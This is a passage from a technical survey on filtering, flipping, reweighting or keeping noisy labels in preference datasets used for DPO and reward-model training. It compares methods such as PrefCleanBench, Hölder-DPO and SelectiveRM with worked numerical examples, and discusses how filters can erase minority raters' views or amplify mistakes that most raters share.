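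It relies on a property of DPO and related methods: if training on one source after another reached the best possible result each time, the changes in log-likelihood would simply add up. Suppose two responses to one prompt have these log-likelihoods:

| Model | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −20 | −19 |
| Trained on source A | −17 | −20 |
| Trained on source B | −21 | −18 |
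| A and B, calculated | −18 | −19 |

Source A changes the log-likelihoods by +3 and −1, and source B by −1 and +1. Adding both changes to the first row gives the last row. The calculated values can be off by the same amount for both responses, so they show which response would be more likely under the combined model but not its exact probability.

Real training never reaches the best possible result, so Tamine and colleagues compared the calculated scores with those of models trained on three, six or nine sources in turn. The differences were at most twice those between repeated runs of the same training.

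The nine sources were parts of UltraFeedback, grouped by where the prompts came from. For every combination of sources, the researchers used the calculated scores to choose one of 16 existing responses to each test prompt, and a reward model rated the choice. The resulting values were broadly similar across three reward models. Most of the sources derived from Flan, a collection of standard language tasks, added little, while two sources of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and UltraChat, stood out as more valuable under one reward model.

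A value for a whole source can't identify wrong labels inside it. If 10% of a supplier's labels are wrong and the rest are useful, the source can still get a high value, and keeping it would keep all the errors. A value near zero could mean that the data have no effect or that good and bad examples cancel out, so deleting a low-valued source could remove many correct labels.

The reward model's biases affect the values too. If it favours long answers, a source whose raters also favour them will look valuable. And because every combination selects from the same 16 responses, the values don't measure whether a source could teach the model to write a better response than any of them.

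## Removing, flipping, re-rating or keeping flagged examples

A filter flags examples whose labels may be wrong, and the developer then has to decide how to treat each one. The developer can remove the example, flip its label, ask a person to rate it again, give it less weight in training, or keep it and use a loss that tolerates errors.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, put most of these options on one scale. They give each preference pair a weight w between 0 and 1. If p is the model's probability that the recorded choice is truly the better response, the probability of seeing the recorded label is

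> w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

With w at 1, this is ordinary DPO. Weights between 0.5 and 1 reduce the pair's effect on training. With w at 0.5, the result is one half whatever the model predicts, so the pair has no effect on training, as if the developer had removed it. With w at 0, the label is reversed. The method, RW-DPO, estimates the weights during training, but a developer who cleans the data first has to decide what to do with the flagged pairs.

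| What is wrong with the example | Treatment that suits it |
|---|---|
| The rater slipped, and the evidence is strong | Flip the label |
| The label may be wrong, but the evidence is mixed | Ask a person, or reduce the weight if nobody is available |
| Both responses are bad, or the prompt gives no basis for choosing | Remove the pair |
| The responses are about equally good | Remove the pair or train on it as a tie |
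| Raters' tastes differ | Keep the label, and collect more ratings if the split matters |
| Random errors that no filter can locate | Keep everything and use a noise-tolerant loss |
| Raters share a bias | Collect new ratings under better instructions |

Flipping only makes sense when there are two possible labels. If a 5 on a five-point scale is wrong, the correct rating could be anything from 1 to 4, so the developer has to collect a new rating or use an estimate such as the neighbours' average in CMADE.

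Cho and colleagues object to removal because it discards what the model could learn from a flipped pair. Their three-way method, which also handles ties, averaged a 60.5% win rate against DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. But it treats a pair as a tie when the model's score gap is close to the average, so a "tie" may only mean that the model hasn't learned the difference yet.

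Reducing a pair's weight is a milder step and needs less certainty. The method in *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives smaller updates to a group of pairs with unusually many flipped labels, but the paper does not present the resulting ranking as an estimate of data quality.

### When flipping reduces the errors

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 preference pairs have wrong labels and a filter flags 1,000 pairs. Flipping corrects every flagged label that was wrong and spoils every one that was right. If p is the filter's precision, the number of wrong labels changes by

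> 1,000 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 1,000 × (1 − 2p)

This is negative only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong.

| Precision | Wrong after flipping, of 10,000 | Wrong after removal, of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2,200 (22.0%) | 1,600 (17.8%) |
| 50% | 2,000 (20.0%) | 1,500 (16.7%) |
| 70% | 1,600 (16.0%) | 1,300 (14.4%) |
| 90% | 1,200 (12.0%) | 1,100 (12.2%) |

Removing flagged pairs lowers the noise rate if the filter's precision is above 20%, the level expected by chance here. Flipping their labels gives a lower noise rate than removal only if precision is above 87.5%, but it keeps 1,000 pairs that removal would discard.

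Few of the filters in earlier sections came close to that level on real labels. Flipping the 100 pairs that people checked for Min and colleagues' length-bias detector would have corrected 47 labels and made 38 correct ones wrong, a net gain of only nine.

Flipping may also add worse errors than it corrects. Raters' mistakes are often random, but a reward model that favours long answers makes mistakes in a consistent direction, and flipping adds those mistakes to the training labels.

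We can work out how confident a model should be before flipping makes sense. Suppose its score gap between two responses is d, the gap is accurate, and random flips affect a share e of all labels. If the recorded label contradicts the model, it may be a flip or the honest choice of a minority. The odds that it is a flip are

> e / (1 − e) × exp(d)

A contradicted label is more likely than not to be a flip only if the gap d is greater than log((1 − e)/e), where e is the fraction of labels that are flipped. This threshold is higher for cleaner datasets, rising from 1.4 when 20% of labels are flipped to 2.9 when 5% are. At the 20% rate, a contradicted label has a 40% chance of being a flip if d is 1 and an 83% chance if d is 3.

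Luo and colleagues prove that no filter can remove this uncertainty using one rating per pair. If flipped and correct labels are equally common, even a filter given every true gap would misclassify 27% of the pairs with a gap of 1. To guarantee finding every flip in a dataset as large as Anthropic-HH, the gaps would have to be about 12, where careful raters prefer the better response by odds of about 160,000 to one. Few real pairs are that clear, which is a good argument for getting a second person's rating.

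If nobody is available to check the labels, requiring several models to agree is a cautious substitute. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) prepared trusted sets of 256 and 512 pairs, flipping a label only when three different language models all judged it wrong.

### Setting the cut-off

The developer can use the estimated noise rate to set a first cut-off. If the estimate is 15% of 20,000 labels, they can start with the 3,000 most suspicious ones. But the filter's ranking is imperfect, so some of those labels will be correct and some wrong labels will rank lower.

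A trusted set shows how quickly precision falls. A random sample of 200 contains only about ten of the 1,000 most suspicious labels, so the developer needs extra checks from the top of the list. Suppose those checks give the following results:

| Position in the ranking | Share wrong | Better choice between flipping and keeping | Errors left by that choice, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 80% | Flip | 200 |
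| 1,001–2,000 | 55% | Flip | 450 |
| 2,001–3,000 | 35% | Keep | 350 |
| 3,001–4,000 | 25% | Keep | 250 |
| 4,001–20,000 | 7% | Keep | 70 |

The last column shows that human review prevents the most errors where the filter is least certain, rather than among the most suspicious labels. With a budget of 1,500 reviews, the developer could flip the 1,000 most suspicious labels automatically, review the next 1,000, and spend the remaining 500 reviews on the third group. If the reviewers make no mistakes, about 1,700 of the original 3,000 errors would remain. Reviewing the 1,500 most suspicious labels instead would leave about 1,900.

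Estimating these shares takes reasonably large samples. With 50 checks, an estimate of 55% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the developer can't tell whether flipping the second group would help or hurt. If the developer has no money for reviews, removing that group is safer than flipping it.

### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

PrefCleanBench, the benchmark that Yeh and Li introduced, is the broadest comparison of these treatments. It tests 13 methods, counting removal and flipping separately, in three families:

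- **Language-model judge.** GPT-4o scores both responses and marks the label as wrong if the rejected one gets the higher score.
- **Reward models.** One method trains eight models on the dataset itself and marks the pairs with the smallest average score gap. The others use a committee of six public reward models and mark a label when all six, or more than half, prefer the rejected response.
- **Rules of thumb.** Two methods keep 6,000 prompts chosen for complexity or variety, without considering the labels. Three more use an "instruction-following difficulty" score, which measures how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response.

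For each cleaned dataset, the researchers trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO. A reward model outside the committee scored the resulting model's answers. The table gives the average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
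| GPT-4o, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| All six models, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| All six models, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Majority of six, remove | **7.287** | **4.253** | **8.478** | **6.834** |
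| Majority of six, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Complex prompts only | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Varied prompts only | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |
| Difficulty, remove | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| Difficulty gap, remove | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 |
| Difficulty gap, flip | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of the committee opposed gave the highest score on all four datasets. It was also fairly cheap. For Anthropic-HH, it took less than six hours on four H200 chips, whereas having GPT-4o judge the same dataset cost about $350.

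### Why removal usually beat flipping

Removal scored higher than flipping in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it hadn't. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. The responses were generic or invented, so neither order of preference was worth teaching. Some flagged labels were correct, and flipping made them wrong.

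The training procedure probably adds to the damage from flipping labels. Its first stage trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, so flipping a label also makes the previously rejected response an example to copy. If both responses are harmful, removing the pair at least keeps them out of that stage.

Bad pairs may also explain why the committee did better than a single judge. Most disagreements between GPT-4o and the committee were over pairs whose responses were of similar quality. When both responses were harmful, GPT-4o had to pick one, so it agreed with the label, and the pair was kept, about half the time. The committee's six models were more likely to split their votes, which led to the pair being removed.

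In one exception on Anthropic-HH, flipping the labels that all six models opposed did better than removing those pairs (6.842 compared with 6.278). A unanimous vote is stronger evidence of a mistake than a bare majority, so flipping is more likely to work. The treatments don't always differ much, though. In Song and colleagues' runs on Anthropic-HH, deleting confirmed errors gave almost the same reward accuracy as repairing them.

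The contrast is largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where removal scored 8.478 and flipping scored 3.179 after the same majority vote. But removing only the pairs that all six models opposed also lowered the score, to 3.273, without flipping any labels. The majority version removes those same pairs and more, yet it has the best score in the column. Label quality alone can't easily explain why a small removal halves the score and a larger one raises it by a third. The tables don't show how much results vary between repeated runs, so the PKU-SafeRLHF figures are weak evidence of how much harm flipping does.

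### How much to remove

These are the reward-gap method's average scores after removing four different shares of the pairs:

| Dataset | No cleaning | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.001 | 6.143 | 5.931 | 6.333 | 6.057 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 3.992 | 3.889 | 3.842 | 3.731 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 5.998 | 6.482 | 5.884 | 5.870 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 5.657 | 6.534 | 6.401 | 6.544 |

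The paper concludes that removing 20% to 30% of examples works best, but the scores don't support such a precise rule. On UltraFeedback, every removal lowered the score, and larger removals lowered it more. On the other datasets, the score rose and fell without a clear pattern. The difficulty-gap method did best with 10% removed on three datasets and with 30% removed on the fourth.

The main results give these methods an advantage because the researchers reported the share that worked best for each dataset. A developer would have to choose the share before seeing the final test results. The majority vote sets its own share, so its scores don't benefit from this selection.

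### Other models and training methods

The researchers repeated the majority-vote removal with seven other preference-training methods. Removal raised the average score in 26 of 28 combinations of method and dataset. The largest exception was on HelpSteer2, where the score for a method called CPO fell from 6.920 to 4.305.

Removal seems to transfer well to other base models on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but hardly at all on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. With four models from 1 to 7 billion parameters, it improved all eight results on the first two datasets but only three of eight on the other two, and one of those three improved by just 0.004.

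Yeh and Li also used two more reward models to score the answers from the main experiment. Majority-vote removal came first in six of the eight comparisons. On UltraFeedback, one of the new reward models ranked the model trained on the original data above every model trained on cleaned data. That reward model belongs to the same family as a committee member, so it isn't fully independent of the filter.

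### What the benchmark leaves open

PrefCleanBench includes neither a neighbour filter nor a Shapley method, so it doesn't test whether either would beat a reward-model committee. It also doesn't compare its filters with random removal. This matters because keeping only the 6,000 prompts with the most complex content, less than 4% of Anthropic-HH, raised the score from 6.001 to 6.720 without any attempt to find wrong labels. Some of the other filters' gains may therefore come from better prompts or a shorter training run.

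The benchmark's second measure, the win-tie rate, can make a method look better than it is because it counts ties as successes. GPT-4o compared answers to 200 prompts from models trained on cleaned and uncleaned data. If two equally good models tie on 30% of prompts, each gets a win-tie rate of 65%. Majority-vote removal also had a 65% win-tie rate on UltraFeedback, with a margin of error of about seven points given the 200 prompts. Reward-gap removal had a 68% win-tie rate on UltraFeedback even though its average score was lower than that of the model trained on uncleaned data.

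Nobody had verified which labels were wrong, so the benchmark couldn't measure how many correct labels each filter removed. A filter that removes honest minority opinions could score well if the judges also favour the majority view.

### Keeping every label and changing the loss

A noise-tolerant loss avoids the choice between removing and flipping. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) introduces one such loss, Hölder-DPO, which shrinks the effect of a contradicted label towards zero. In the paper's analysis, a pair's usual influence on the model is multiplied by p^γ, where p is the model's probability for the recorded choice and γ is a setting, normally 2.

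Wang and colleagues, who had pointed out that the standard loss gives too much weight to labels that disagree with the model, use another correction. Their loss is

> −log [(exp(gap) + a) / (exp(gap) + 1)], with a = e/(1 − e)

where e is the assumed noise rate and the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The table compares the strength of the update under each loss.

| Score gap for the recorded choice | Ordinary DPO | Wang and colleagues, e = 20% | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
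|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

Both alternatives give almost no weight to a label that strongly contradicts the model. This protects the model from flipped labels, but it also makes it harder for correct labels to fix the model's errors. If the model starts out with a strong preference for a flattering answer, the labels that could correct it will have almost no effect.

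Wang and colleagues prove that their loss still works if the assumed noise rate is too high, which helps because the true rate is usually unknown. They tested the loss on a small Llama model after flipping an additional 40% of the helpfulness labels in Anthropic-HH. The model's win rate over its starting version fell from 85.4% to 69.8% with DPO, but only from 90.8% to 85.6% with their loss. However, the proof assumes that each pair has one answer that every careful judge would choose. If 70% of people prefer one style and 30% prefer another, a loss that assumes 30% noise will train the model to predict the majority's choice with certainty.

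### Hölder-DPO as a filter

Fujisawa and colleagues also use their trained model to find wrong labels, which requires no trusted set. They use a formula to estimate the noise rate from the model's probabilities, then flag that share of the pairs, starting with those with the least probable labels.

One test of this method used 10,000 pairs of generated film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. With γ at 2, the method estimated 24% noise and 93% of its flags were correct, so it found about 55% of the flipped labels. With γ at 6, it estimated 41% noise, 83% of its flags were correct, and it found about 86% of the flipped labels. The second estimate is closer to the true noise rate, but a developer with real data wouldn't know which setting to trust.

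With γ set to 2, the method estimated about 25% noise in the original Anthropic-HH labels. The removed pairs often had a harmful prompt, with both responses giving the requested information. As in PrefCleanBench, removing such pairs makes more sense than flipping them.

Ordinary DPO trained on the cleaned data then had a higher win rate than Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. This favours filtering with the tolerant loss first, then training with a simple loss. The comparison used one dataset and one small model, Phi-2, and no one measured how many of the removed labels were wrong.

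PrefCleanBench also suggests that cleaning and noise-tolerant training can work together. Robust DPO, which corrects for an assumed noise rate, scored below ordinary DPO on all four original datasets, but majority-vote removal improved its score on each. Wang and colleagues, who tuned each method, found that robust DPO did better than ordinary DPO on Anthropic-HH, but they note that it can do worse if the assumed noise rate is wrong.

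### Leaving examples out during training

SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, temporarily removes examples while training a reward model on single ratings. At each step, it pairs recorded ratings with the model's predictions for the same or similar responses. A match is worse if the embeddings are far apart or the rating and prediction disagree. The method keeps the best matches up to a chosen share of the data and ignores the unmatched ratings. This makes it a kind of neighbour filter, but ignored examples can return later as the model's predictions change.

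The researchers flipped labels in three datasets and tested the models on labels they had left unchanged. SelectiveRM had a lower squared error than ordinary training:

| Training | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Matching by similarity, no examples left out | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
| Examples left out, no similarity | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
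| Both (SelectiveRM) | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Most of the gain is available without comparing embeddings, which suggests that leaving out contradicted ratings matters more than the neighbour search. When the reward models then guided the training of Qwen2.5-7B, its safety score on HarmBench, a set of attempts to provoke harmful answers, was 0.745 with SelectiveRM, compared with 0.727 with ordinary training.

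The share of examples to keep is one minus the estimated noise rate. Tests with different noise rates support this rule, but it depends on a good estimate. The researchers used Cleanlab, a confident-learning library, which flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.1% of UltraFeedback and 39% of Anthropic-HH. For Anthropic-HH, it assessed 321,600 ratings, exactly twice the number of training pairs. This suggests that the researchers split each pair into a "good" and a "bad" response, the same step that produced misleading labels in the audit of safety datasets. Using 39% as the noise estimate would remove many examples whose original comparison was correct.

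As the researchers acknowledge, SelectiveRM also shares the neighbour filters' weakness against errors that follow a consistent pattern.

### Dataset size and noise level

When a dataset is large, removing examples does little harm, and neither does keeping a few wrong labels. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, tested this trade-off on three Russian text datasets, which cover emotion recognition, whether a sentence is acceptable Russian (RuCoLA), and whether one sentence follows from another (TERRa). These are classification labels rather than opinions about chatbot responses, but the study includes the random-removal control that PrefCleanBench lacks.

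It compares confident learning with Dataset Cartography, which tracks the model's probability for each recorded label during training and removes labels that stay improbable. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the classes.

| | Emotions | RuCoLA | TERRa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 49,123 | 8,524 | 2,337 |
| F1 without filtering | 0.935 | 0.664 | 0.644 |
| Removed by confident learning | 3.7% | 18.4% | 35.5% |
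| F1 after confident learning | 0.932 | 0.626 | 0.658 |
| F1 after removing as many at random | 0.933 | 0.610 | 0.523 |
| Removed by Dataset Cartography | 9.3% | 14.5% | 11.0% |
| F1 after Dataset Cartography | 0.926 | 0.644 | 0.644 |
| F1 after removing as many at random | 0.924 | 0.630 | 0.585 |

On the large emotion dataset, confident learning did no better than random removal, although the abstract reports that targeted removal beat random removal in every case. The model was already accurate, and there were few suspected errors. On RuCoLA, removing examples with either filter worked better than removing them at random, but the model still got worse. One likely reason is that 1,289 of the 1,567 examples removed by confident learning came from the smaller "unacceptable" class, where losing examples does the most harm.

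Only TERRa improved, and only with confident learning. Random removal seriously hurt performance on TERRa, so the filter must have kept many of the useful examples. But the improvement over no filtering is roughly four more correct answers on a test set of about 290, and each result comes from a single training run. The 35.5% is also unlikely to measure only noise, since a model with an F1 of 0.64 will disagree with many correct labels.

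Shevchenko and Bruches recommend confident learning for small, noisy datasets. But three datasets are too few to separate the effect of size from that of noise, and nobody checked the flagged labels by hand. TERRa had only 829 flags, so it would be practical for a person to review them all and keep the correct examples that automatic removal discards.

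## How filtering fails and how to notice it

A filter that works badly still flags labels and produces a smaller dataset, so it is hard to tell from its output that something is wrong. Each kind of failure needs its own check.

### Mistakes that most raters share

Suppose that in 1,000 preference pairs, the user asks for studies on a medical question. One response cites invented studies and the other says there is little evidence. Few raters look up the citations, and 70% choose the response with the invented studies. If a filter takes a majority vote among each pair's nine nearest neighbours, and those neighbours are all pairs of this kind, the vote favours the invented studies about 90% of the time.

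The filter therefore flags 270 of the 300 correct labels but only 69 of the 700 wrong ones. Removing the flagged pairs raises the share of wrong labels from 70% to 95%. Using more neighbours makes this worse, because the majority label among 25 neighbours would favour the invented studies 98% of the time.

Accuracy on ordinary test labels won't reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same mistakes. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, demonstrated this on TweetNLP, a collection of tweets in which experts marked each word's part of speech and crowd workers later did the same. They put crowd errors into the expert labels in two ways and trained a model on each version:

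| Source of the errors | Wrong labels | Accuracy on the noisy test labels | Accuracy on the expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual workers who disagreed with the experts | 5% | 89.3% | 92.8% |
| Majority vote of the workers | 20% | 89.3% | 82.0% |

In the first row, errors in the test labels make the model look worse than it is. In the second, the model has learned the crowd's mistakes, and repeating them is scored as correct. A developer who had only the noisy labels would see 89.3% in both cases.

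To find mistakes that most raters share, a developer can have experts re-rate a sample from each topic and compare their answers with the raters' majority. Where the two consistently differ, the developer needs new ratings under better instructions, such as a requirement to look up citations. KNN-Shapley can also catch shared mistakes if experts supplied the trusted set. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that reinforcement learning amplifies the errors a reward model has memorised, so missed errors do more harm later.

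### Why random flips make filters look good

Most tests of filters still use artificial errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes flipping randomly chosen pairs as a standard way to simulate noise.

Chong and colleagues measured how much easier such flips are to find than human errors. They compared a model's losses on wrong labels with its losses on correct ones using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount one set of losses would have to shift to match the other. A small distance means the errors are hard to separate from correct labels.

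| Source of the wrong labels | TweetNLP | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 5.62 | 5.04 |
| Flips between particular classes | 5.23 | 4.91 |
| Single dissenting labels | 4.02 | – |
| All the dissenting labels of some workers | 3.44 | – |
| Majority vote of the workers | 2.33 | – |
| Real errors | – | 2.67 |

Real errors in the film reviews were about half as far from correct labels as random flips were. The true distance is probably even smaller, because the researchers confirmed real errors only among labels a detector had already flagged.

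Random flips often hit clear-cut examples, where a wrong label stands out. People make more of their mistakes on confusing examples, where even the correct label may have a high loss. Random flips also rarely affect most of an example's neighbours at once, which helps any filter that relies on a vote among neighbours.

Chong and colleagues ranked labels by their loss and selected those with the highest loss, taking as many as there were errors in the dataset. With 5% of labels wrong, 66% of the selected labels were errors, 13 times the rate expected by chance, but with the workers' majority votes, 48% were errors, only 2.3 times the chance rate.

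*Learning Where It Matters* includes a harder test in which labels are flipped to favour shorter responses, so the errors follow a pattern. Developers with several ratings per example can also test a filter on real dissenting labels, as Chong and colleagues did. This works best for factual judgements, where a dissenting label is less likely to reflect taste.

### Rare topics

When a reply's nearest neighbours are about other subjects, a neighbour filter can favour the dataset's most common label regardless of the reply's quality. Suppose 80% of the replies in a dataset have a thumbs up and only one is about beekeeping. As with the Welsh questions mentioned earlier, its nine nearest neighbours are about other subjects, such as gardening or insects. The filter would flag a thumbs down on the beekeeping reply 98% of the time and a thumbs up 2% of the time, whichever label was correct.

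A few relevant neighbours are not enough to prevent this. If the dataset had four more beekeeping replies, all with a thumbs down, the filter would still flag the first one whenever its other five neighbours all had a thumbs up. This happens a third of the time.

One symptom of a failing filter is a high rate of flags in small topics, especially on the less common label. The developer can sort examples by the distance to their ninth neighbour, divide them into groups, and have people review some flags from each group. If precision drops sharply beyond some distance, that distance is a sensible maximum for the filter. Reviewing unusual examples by hand is also a good use of a small review budget, because if they make up 2% of 20,000 replies, there are only 400 to read.

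### A consistent minority

Suppose 50 raters each judge 20 pairs of answers to health questions. In each pair, one answer is direct and the other first asks about symptoms. Forty raters always prefer the direct answer, and ten always prefer the one that asks first. The dataset then has 800 labels for direct answers and 200 for asking first, and none of them are mistakes.

A vote of nine neighbours flags 196 of the 200 minority labels and 16 of the 800 majority labels. Removing the flagged labels cuts the minority's share from 20% to 0.5%. The best-fitting reward gap between the two kinds of answer rises from 1.4 to 5.3, so raters who split four to one now look almost unanimous.

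The filter produced the same counts earlier, when 20% of labels were flipped at random and the embedding was perfect. The two cases can be distinguished by checking which rater gave each label, but not from the labels and texts alone. If the errors were random, each rater would have about four of their 20 labels flagged. Here, nearly all the labels from ten raters are flagged and almost none from the other 40.

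This pattern occurs in real data too. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed judgements of whether one sentence follows from another and found that disagreement came mostly from stable differences between annotators, with some pairs consistently agreeing and others consistently diverging.

A rater with many flags could also be a spammer who clicks without reading. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that spammers are often less random than honest raters, so random-looking answers are not a reliable sign of spam. Several common spam filters identified spammers about equally well, but some were far more likely than others to remove honest raters with minority opinions. A better test is whether a rater's choices depend on the content. When the two responses are swapped, a rater who prefers responses that ask about symptoms will follow the preferred response to its new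 position, while a spammer who always picks the first response will still pick whichever comes first.

### Keeping disagreement while removing slips

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* ("Selbstzweck" is German for "an end in itself"), Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue for keeping disagreement in preference data. They argue that the data should represent the people a model will serve, so developers should recruit raters to match that population and publish each rater's labels instead of a single consensus. They don't defend labels that result from carelessness or misread instructions, and they acknowledge that these are hard to separate from genuine variation in practice.

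Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 scores. The model predicted almost as large a gap between two responses when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions (1.34 points on average) as when they agreed (1.57 points). A neighbour filter would delete the dissenting labels, which would push the model further towards treating divisive pairs like clear ones.

The case for filtering is that some of these disagreements include real mistakes. For *VariErr NLI*, four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who wrote them. The study counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own reason. This removed 129 of 878 labels, about 15%, but left an average of 1.5 labels per sentence pair. The sentence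 pairs came from a set chosen for disagreement, so ordinary datasets may have a different mix of errors and valid disagreements.

Leaving spam in the data can harm the minority too. *NUTMEG* (2025) introduces a statistical model for separating consistent disagreement between groups from spam. In its simulations, the model recovered most of the true labels but was less accurate for the minority, partly because some examples had too few minority raters. Accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as the spam rate rose from 0 to 25%. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), which examined minority labels about sexism, recommends removing noise first if the annotations are very noisy.

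These two positions are compatible if the evidence for removing a label comes from the rater who gave it rather than from other people's votes. A developer can show flagged pairs to their original raters again, without the old label, and remove only those on which a rater changes their mind and can't defend the first choice. This isn't possible with datasets that don't record who rated each pair, which is a good reason to be cautious about filtering them.

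Keeping conflicting labels helps only if the model can represent disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models still made overly decisive predictions when trained on every rater's label. Their alternative predicts a distribution of scores for each response, and raised the AUROC for distinguishing pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on by 0.16.

### Trusted sets that reflect a few judges

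A trusted set protects against the raters' shared mistakes, but it can also replace their tastes with those of a few judges. KNN-Shapley makes this easy to calculate. Suppose users have rated long replies to simple questions, and the judges have rated similar replies for the trusted set. If a share q of the trusted labels are thumbs down, then a training reply that is the i-th nearest to each of these trusted replies is worth more with a thumbs down than with a thumbs up, by

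> (2q − 1) / max(K, i)

The users' other ratings raise or lower both values equally, so they don't affect the difference. If two of three judges dislike long replies and each judge supplies a third of the labels, q is 2/3 and the difference is 1/(3K) for a reply among the K nearest. A thumbs down therefore has the higher value, even if 90% of users like long replies. Removing the lowest-valued ratings then removes many honest thumbs up.

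The trained model will do well on the held-back part of the trusted set, because the same judges labelled that part and the part used for filtering. The warning sign is an improvement on the held-back part that disappears when other people judge the model.

More careful labels can also keep some of the bias in careless ones. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, trained models to detect toxic online comments, using 46,232 comments with human labels and 878,620 with noisier labels from neural networks. They measured bias on pairs of harmless comments in which one comment mentioned an identity group. An unbiased model would score the one mentioning the group as more toxic in 50% of pairs.

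Every model did so between 67.7% and 68.2% of the time, including one trained only on the human labels. Further training on the human labels after using all the data raised AUROC from about 94.3% to 94.9% but barely changed this bias. The study didn't test a Shapley filter, but it shows how a small, careful set can improve accuracy without removing a bias it contains.

A developer can check for this problem by having a second group of judges with different backgrounds label the same trusted examples, then recalculating the values and comparing the two rankings. If a training example moves from the bottom of one ranking to the top of the other, its value depends on whose taste the trusted set represents. When the aim is to find slips, the safest remedy is to keep only the trusted examples on which both groups agree, so that the filter has little basis for penalising either taste.

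### Difficult pairs with correct labels

A pair can have a high loss because its label is wrong or because the difference between the responses is subtle. Studies disagree about whether correctly labelled but difficult pairs help training.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training on difficult preference pairs as well as easy ones lowered the win rate by 9.4% on average. To estimate difficulty, the researchers trained DPO models on half of a dataset and measured the loss on the other half, repeating this with several splits. Models learned the pairs in a consistent order across runs, which suggests that some pairs really are harder than others.

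The researchers then flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. This didn't prevent the decline, so they conclude that wrong labels weren't the main cause. The test is weaker than it sounds, because flipping them all would have made the data worse even if a quarter of those labels had been wrong.

Larger models handled difficult pairs better. Training worked best on the easiest 64% of pairs for a model with 3 billion parameters, and on the easiest 81% for one with 14 billion. A developer who deletes the hardest pairs may therefore lose data that a later model could use.

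Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They scored each pair with an existing DPO model and kept the 10% in which the chosen response had the smallest advantage. The table gives win rates adjusted for answer length after DPO training on four datasets. The last column shows their test of Gao and colleagues' method, limited to 10% of the data.

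| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Hardest 10% | Gao and colleagues' method, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.84 | 16.58 | 17.92 | 16.58 |
| Skywork | 18.13 | 19.60 | 20.56 | 17.46 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.44 | 17.53 | 18.41 | 16.69 |
| RLHFlow | 18.74 | 18.57 | 19.85 | 18.09 |

Selecting the hardest pairs beat random selection on every dataset. Gao and colleagues' method did not beat random selection on any of them, although it was designed to keep far more of the data. Qi and colleagues also rank pairs with negative gaps first, so their selection favours the pairs whose labels conflict most strongly with the scoring model's scores. A label filter would probably delete many of the same pairs.

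The studies use different models and definitions of difficulty, which probably explains part of the conflict. The training loss matters too. When two responses are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, avoid this by using DPO only on pairs with a clear difference in ratings. On the pairs with the closest ratings, about a tenth of UltraFeedback, they train the model to imitate the chosen response.

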